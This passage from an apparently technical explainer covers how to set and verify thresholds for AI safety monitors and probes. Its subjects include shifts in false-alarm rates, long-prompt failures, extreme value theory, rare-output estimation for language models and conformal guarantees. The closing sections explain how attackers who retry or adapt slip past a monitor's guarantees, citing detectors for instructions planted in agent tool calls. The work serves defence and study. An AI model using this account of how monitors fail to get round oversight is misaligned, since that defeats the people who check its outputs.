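| Simulated misuse attempts and harmless tasks | 0.21% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Short cybersecurity conversations from a vendor | 3.6% | 9.6% |
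| Agent conversations from a second vendor | 1.8% | 19.3% |

The last row has a wide margin of error, but the general pattern is clear. A threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on difficult conversations can give a far lower rate in everyday use, and one that gives 5% in everyday use can give a far higher rate on difficult conversations.

Even the lowest false-positive rates produce many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a million coding sessions contain 100 harmful ones, and the probe detects harmful sessions as often as it did in the test. It would raise about 94 true alarms and 5,600 false ones at the 5% setting, and about 80 true alarms and 900 false ones at the 1% setting. The figure of 900 is rough, because the 0.09% rate behind it comes from only three flagged sessions.

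### From short to long inputs

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often fail on very long ones. Their short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts, mostly program code, averaged more than 900,000. The table shows results for five ways of combining token scores.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
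|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average of any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores across a prompt dilutes the evidence, since a harmful request of 100 tokens is only one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the maximum causes false alarms, because every extra harmless token is another chance of a high score. The 82% is an extreme case, and a similar probe with fewer maxima flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. Taking the maximum over short windows largely avoided both problems. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

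Part of the failure comes from the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues chose using only short prompts. The probe that flagged 82% of long harmless prompts missed no long attacks, so a higher threshold for long prompts might have removed many false alarms while missing few attacks. Scoring some long harmless prompts to set a threshold takes much less work than training on them.

Separate thresholds can share one overall limit on false alarms. Suppose 1% of traffic consists of long prompts and the overall limit is 0.1%. The developer could allow a false-alarm rate of 1% on long prompts if the rate on short ones is 0.091%. Steland (2025), in *Adaptive Thresholds for Monitoring and Screening in Imbalanced Samples*, studies rules that lower the threshold for rare groups while keeping the total false-alarm rate fixed. The reasoning is that rare groups are often the risky ones, and a single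 threshold is set largely without regard to them. In the example, the monitor could catch more attacks in long prompts while the threshold for short prompts barely changed.

### Small shifts in the tail

Scores can drift when a developer updates the model or new users arrive, even if length doesn't change. If the threshold is far out in the tail, a small drift has a large effect on how often the monitor flags.

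In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how strongly a language model's activations pointed in a "harmful" direction on harmless WildChat prompts. Thresholds 1.1, 2.1 and 3.4 standard deviations above the average score flagged 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the prompts, respectively. If every harmless score rose by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold meant to flag 0.1% would flag 1%.

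When about 1 in 1,000 harmless messages scores above the threshold, a rise of only about 0.4 standard deviations in the harmless logits doubles the false alarms. If the standard deviation is 2, that is a rise of 0.8. At a million harmless messages a day, false alarms would increase from 1,000 to 2,000. If the threshold were at the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, the same rise would increase the share above it from 50% to 66%.

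In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases.

Resetting the threshold using recent messages that reviewers have confirmed as harmless is safer than resetting it every day to flag the top 0.1% of all recent traffic. The daily reset keeps the number of alarms steady, but not the false-alarm rate, because recent traffic includes harmful messages. If harmful messages rose from 100 to 5,000 per million, the threshold would rise with them, and the monitor would still raise only 1,000 alarms per million messages and miss at least 4,000 harmful ones. It is also safer to investigate any sudden change in the number of alarms.

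## How can error rates too rare to count be estimated?

To show by counting that a monitor is wrong less than once in 100,000 cases, a developer needs about 300,000 labelled cases with no errors. Extreme value theory and rare-event sampling can give estimates from far fewer cases, but they rely on assumptions about unseen cases. Some methods guarantee a false-alarm rate without assuming a shape for the tail, but they need about as much data as counting, and the guarantee fails if users adapt to the monitor.

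### What counting can show

If a monitor's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This chance is 5% when np is about 3. A developer who sees no errors in n cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

Drug companies use this "rule of three" to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no patient had during a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on 300,000 harmless messages, of which 3,000 are in Welsh. The upper limit on the false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000 for all messages, but 1 in 1,000 for the Welsh ones.

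Every error found raises the number of cases needed.

| Errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 |

False alarms are fairly easy to count, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless and reviewers only have to read the messages that the monitor flags. Misses are much harder to count, because all 300,000 cases have to be harmful. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, collecting that many means finding every harmful message among 3 billion. Writing a hundred variations on each known attack doesn't solve the problem, because the variations aren't independent cases.

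An error rate estimated from only a few errors is imprecise. If ten of 10,000 harmless cases pass a threshold, the measured false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At a million harmless messages a day, that means between 480 and 1,840 false alarms. Measuring the rate to within 10% of its true value takes about 400 false alarms, which requires 400,000 harmless cases if the rate is 0.1% and 40 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

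### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. For most common distributions, the values above a high enough cut-off closely follow a generalised Pareto distribution. A developer can fit this distribution to the few hundred highest harmless scores and extend it to scores that no harmless case in the sample has reached:

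P(Z > τ) = P(Z > u) × (1 + ξ(τ − u)/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here Z is the logit of a harmless case, u is the cut-off and τ is the alarm threshold. P(Z > u) is the share of harmless cases above the cut-off, which the developer can find by counting. The scale s measures how far scores above the cut-off typically exceed it.

The shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is 0, the last factor becomes e^(−(τ − u)/s), so the share falls by a factor of e each time τ rises by s. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very high scores are more common than when ξ is 0. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + s/|ξ|.

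Suppose 500 of 10,000 harmless messages have a logit above 2, and s is 1. The table gives the threshold needed for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 under three values of ξ. The last column gives the actual false-alarm rate if the developer assumes ξ is 0 and therefore sets the threshold at 10.5.

| True shape ξ | Threshold needed | Actual rate at a threshold of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 1 in 4 billion |
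| 0 | 10.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 1 in 9,500 |

With 500 scores above the cut-off, the 95% margin of error on ξ is about 0.09, so the data are barely enough to distinguish these three cases. A lower cut-off leaves more scores to fit, but the generalised Pareto distribution may fit them less well.

Logits are better than probabilities for fitting the tail. In the middle row of the table, the threshold of 10.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.99997. If a fit on the probability scale puts the threshold too low by 0.0001, the monitor raises nearly five times as many false alarms. The same error on the logit scale changes the rate by about 0.01%. Fitting the tail to probabilities also fails if the highest ones have rounded to exactly 1, because the differences between them are lost.

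Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues applied the method to COVID-19 antibody tests in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (2024). They wanted a cut-off at which at most 0.5% of people without antibodies would test positive. They fitted the tail to the top 5% or 10% of negative samples and set ξ to 0, which earlier work had found preferable for small samples. In simulations with 50 or 200 negative samples, this gave the least biased cut-offs for a 0.5% target. For a 5% target, the sample quantile worked well. Fitting a normal distribution to the whole sample gave considerable bias.

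A small reduction in the false-positive rate can mean detecting far fewer positive samples. On one of the antibody tests, a cut-off from the fitted tail gave 0.7% false positives and detected 27% of positive samples, while a cut-off from a log-normal distribution gave 2.2% and detected 63%. A rate of 1 in 200 is close to what can be measured directly with 200 samples, so the study involves very little extrapolation and is weak evidence that the method works at 1 in 100,000.

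### Missing almost no harmful cases

A developer can use the same theory to reduce misses by fitting the lowest scores of harmful examples. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) studies classifiers whose miss rate has to be well below 1/N, where N is the number of harmful examples available.

A threshold set just below the lowest-scoring of N harmful examples catches all N, but a new harmful case still has a chance of about 1/(N + 1) of scoring below it. Methods that assume nothing about the tail can't do better. With 100 harmful examples and a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that this threshold meets the target is only about 1%.

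Gruffaz and colleagues therefore set the threshold some margin below the lowest harmful logit. With 100 harmful examples, they take the ten lowest logits and calculate how far below the eleventh they are on average. If the tail looks exponential, the margin is about three times this average. For example, if the average is 0.8 and the lowest harmful logit is 1.5, the threshold becomes −0.9. If the tail seems to have an end point, they estimate that point and put the threshold there.

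They prove that, with high probability, this kind of margin makes the miss rate shrink faster than 1/N as N grows, under several conditions:

- The tail of the harmful scores can't be heavy, so ξ must be 0 or negative. With a heavy tail, the margin might have to be so large that the monitor flags everything.
- The tail has to approach the generalised Pareto shape quickly. Log-normal scores, for example, approach it too slowly.
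- The average distance past the cut-off must be close to its true value, with large errors being exponentially unlikely.

For the classifier to be useful, some harmless cases must also score lower than every harmful one. The method tests for this first and flags everything if the difference could be due to chance. Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are hard or impossible to verify in practice, and present the theory mainly as motivation for the algorithm.

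In tests on credit card fraud, corruption and two cancer-screening data sets, the method compared well with existing ones on the number of harmless cases cleared per harmful case missed. But even the data set with the most harmful cases had only 492. If a classifier caught all of them, the rule of three would show only that its miss rate is below about 0.6%.

The method is also sensitive to wrong labels. The threshold depends on the lowest-scoring harmful example, so one harmless message mislabeled as harmful can lower it a lot. Gruffaz and colleagues tried using a quantile instead of the minimum, but this caused more misses when the labels were correct.

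### A fitted tail guarantees nothing

In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) discuss monitors for physical systems such as vehicles. They call a threshold set from a fitted tail "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee."

A smooth curve fitted to a sample can't reveal a separate group of cases that the sample lacks. Suppose one harmless message in 50,000 is a toxicology exam question with a logit of 12. A sample of 10,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing no such questions. In the earlier example, these questions would triple the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 10.5, from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and the fit would give no sign of the increase.

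Spotorno and colleagues recommend checking whether the fit is stable across several cut-offs, and carrying the uncertainty in s and ξ through to the threshold. If neighbouring scores depend on each other, the fit has to allow for that. The developer then tests the chosen threshold once on untouched data and reports the false-alarm rate with an interval.

Such a test can more easily show that a fit is wrong than that it is right. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a test on 30,000 harmless cases should produce 0.3 alarms on average. Three or more alarms would be strong evidence against the fit, because at that rate they would occur only about 0.4% of the time. No alarms would show only that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

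### Rare outputs of language models

Developers also want to know how often a language model itself will do something rare and harmful. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes one way to estimate this. Researchers measure the probability that each of many test prompts produces a harmful response, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to the much larger number that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives the full method, which uses extreme value theory for the extrapolation, and leaves tests of the fit and estimates of uncertainty to future work.

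Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how likely a model is to choose a particular next token when its input is drawn at random from a precisely defined distribution. This problem is narrower and easier to check. They used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

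One group of methods used importance sampling. These methods draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more common, then weight each input by how likely it is under the original distribution relative to the altered one. Suppose the target appears for 1 in 100 altered inputs, and each input that produces it is 100,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original. The estimate is then 0.01 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10 million.

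Other methods extrapolated from the model's activations or logits. The simplest fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and did little better than always guessing the same number. A better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

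Importance sampling gave the best results, but it has to find at least one input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton point out that finding one would be infeasible for a model that computes a cryptographic hash, even though the probability of any particular hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Later work extends importance sampling to whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make it less safe, samples responses from the altered model and reweights them. This gives estimates of around 1 in 10,000 for the probability of a harmful response, using 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 responses would most likely include no harmful ones, which would show only that the probability is below 0.6%.

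### Multiplying through rising levels

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used Wu and Hilton's benchmark to test a method that reaches a rare event in stages. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model chooses the target when the score passes 0. They set a series of rising levels, L_1 to L_K, with the last one at 0. Since a score can't pass a level without passing all the lower ones,

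P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L_1) × P(score ≥ L_2 | score ≥ L_1) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

Each factor is large enough to count. If one point in ten passes each of seven levels, the estimate is 1 in 10 million.

The method works on activations instead of text:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's final-layer activations on ordinary inputs, and draw a set of points from it.
2. Choose a level that some of the points pass, and record the share that do.
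3. Discard the points below the level and replace them with copies of the others.
4. Move the points by small random steps that keep them plausible under the fitted distribution, and reject any step that takes a point below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares.

Squared error is useless for comparing such estimates because it barely distinguishes 1 in a billion from 1 in 10 million. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, q/q̂ − ln(q/q̂) − 1, where q is the true probability and q̂ the estimate. This loss depends only on the ratio of the two, but it is infinite when the estimate is 0. They avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

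Parulekar and Liu propose a proper scoring rule that stays finite:

loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = q̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at an estimate of 0. The factor in front keeps the loss from a tenfold error about the same whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both give a loss of about 3.0. At α = 2, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss when ε is 0, the loss is 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate.

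Which method did best depended on α. At α = 1.5, the method with rising levels beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had hidden these failures, which may be why importance sampling ranked first in their tests.

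Individual estimates were still rough. Across the methods, the standard deviation of the errors from token to token ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten (a factor of 4 to more than 1,000). The true probabilities are uncertain too, since a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

Parulekar and Liu describe their method as estimation rather than certification. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, and some activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids both problems by copying and discarding partly written responses instead of activations. It proves that the estimate is correct on average for any number of partial responses, but a single run can still return 0 if no response reaches the rare event.

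### Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate

A developer who can collect enough harmless cases can guarantee a false-alarm rate without assuming any shape for the tail. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) for a monitor that scores a response after every step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. An alarm at any step of a safe response counts as a false alarm.

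They compare two ways of setting the threshold. The first, conformal risk control, uses n safe responses and picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(a + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where a is the number of safe responses with an alarm at any step, and ε is now the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. This is the earlier quantile rule for harmless scores, applied to the most alarming score in each response, so a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 safe responses again allow at most nine alarms.

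The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples. If many developers each used this rule with their own 10,000 responses, about 46% would get a true rate above 0.1%.

The second rule gives more assurance because it requires an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate to stay below ε, so that only a small share of developers, such as 5%, would exceed ε. With an exact binomial limit, the threshold in this example could produce at most four alarms instead of nine, so the monitor would catch fewer harmful responses.

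Both rules still need data. *ConfGuard* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to AI agents that plan machine maintenance, notes that the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 cases, where ε is the limit. A limit of 5% needs 19 cases, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 needs 99,999. The stricter rule needs about 300,000 cases for the 1 in 100,000 limit, the same as the rule of three.

Schirmer and colleagues tested false-alarm limits of 5% to 50%, far higher than would be acceptable for most monitors in use. Both rules kept false alarms within the limit on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful conversations. They also raised correct alarms earlier than more complex methods did. On the mathematics problems, these alarms came about halfway through the solution.

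A guarantee about false alarms doesn't limit misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The monitor caught nearly all harmful responses in one data set when it used a classifier trained to spot harm token by token, but fewer than 80% in another when it used Llama Guard, even at the loosest limits on false alarms. The same rules can limit misses instead if they are calibrated only on harmful cases, but false alarms then rise.

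### Why adaptive users break the guarantee

Both rules assume that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint probabilities. Each response counts as one case, so the steps within it can depend on each other in any way, but future responses have to resemble the calibration ones.

Attackers deliberately violate this assumption. Suppose a developer has limited the miss rate to 1% on a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who tries 100 versions of a request, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, an input altered to fool the system is no longer exchangeable with clean calibration data. Extending the guarantee to such inputs requires calculating the worst possible loss for each calibration case over all allowed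 changes, which is difficult.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested systems that check an AI agent's tool calls for instructions planted by an attacker. When the attacker chose the successful attack that was hardest to detect, a system with one fixed threshold had a violation rate of 3.6% to 6.5%, above the 2% limit. Setting a separate threshold for each field of a tool call kept the rate at 0.0% against these attacks, but the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the new thresholds.

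Even without an attack, ordinary users can break the assumption. Someone whose harmless chemistry question sets off an alarm may reword and resend it five times. Messages that are hard for the monitor to classify then become more common than they were in the calibration data, and the false-alarm rate rises above its limit.
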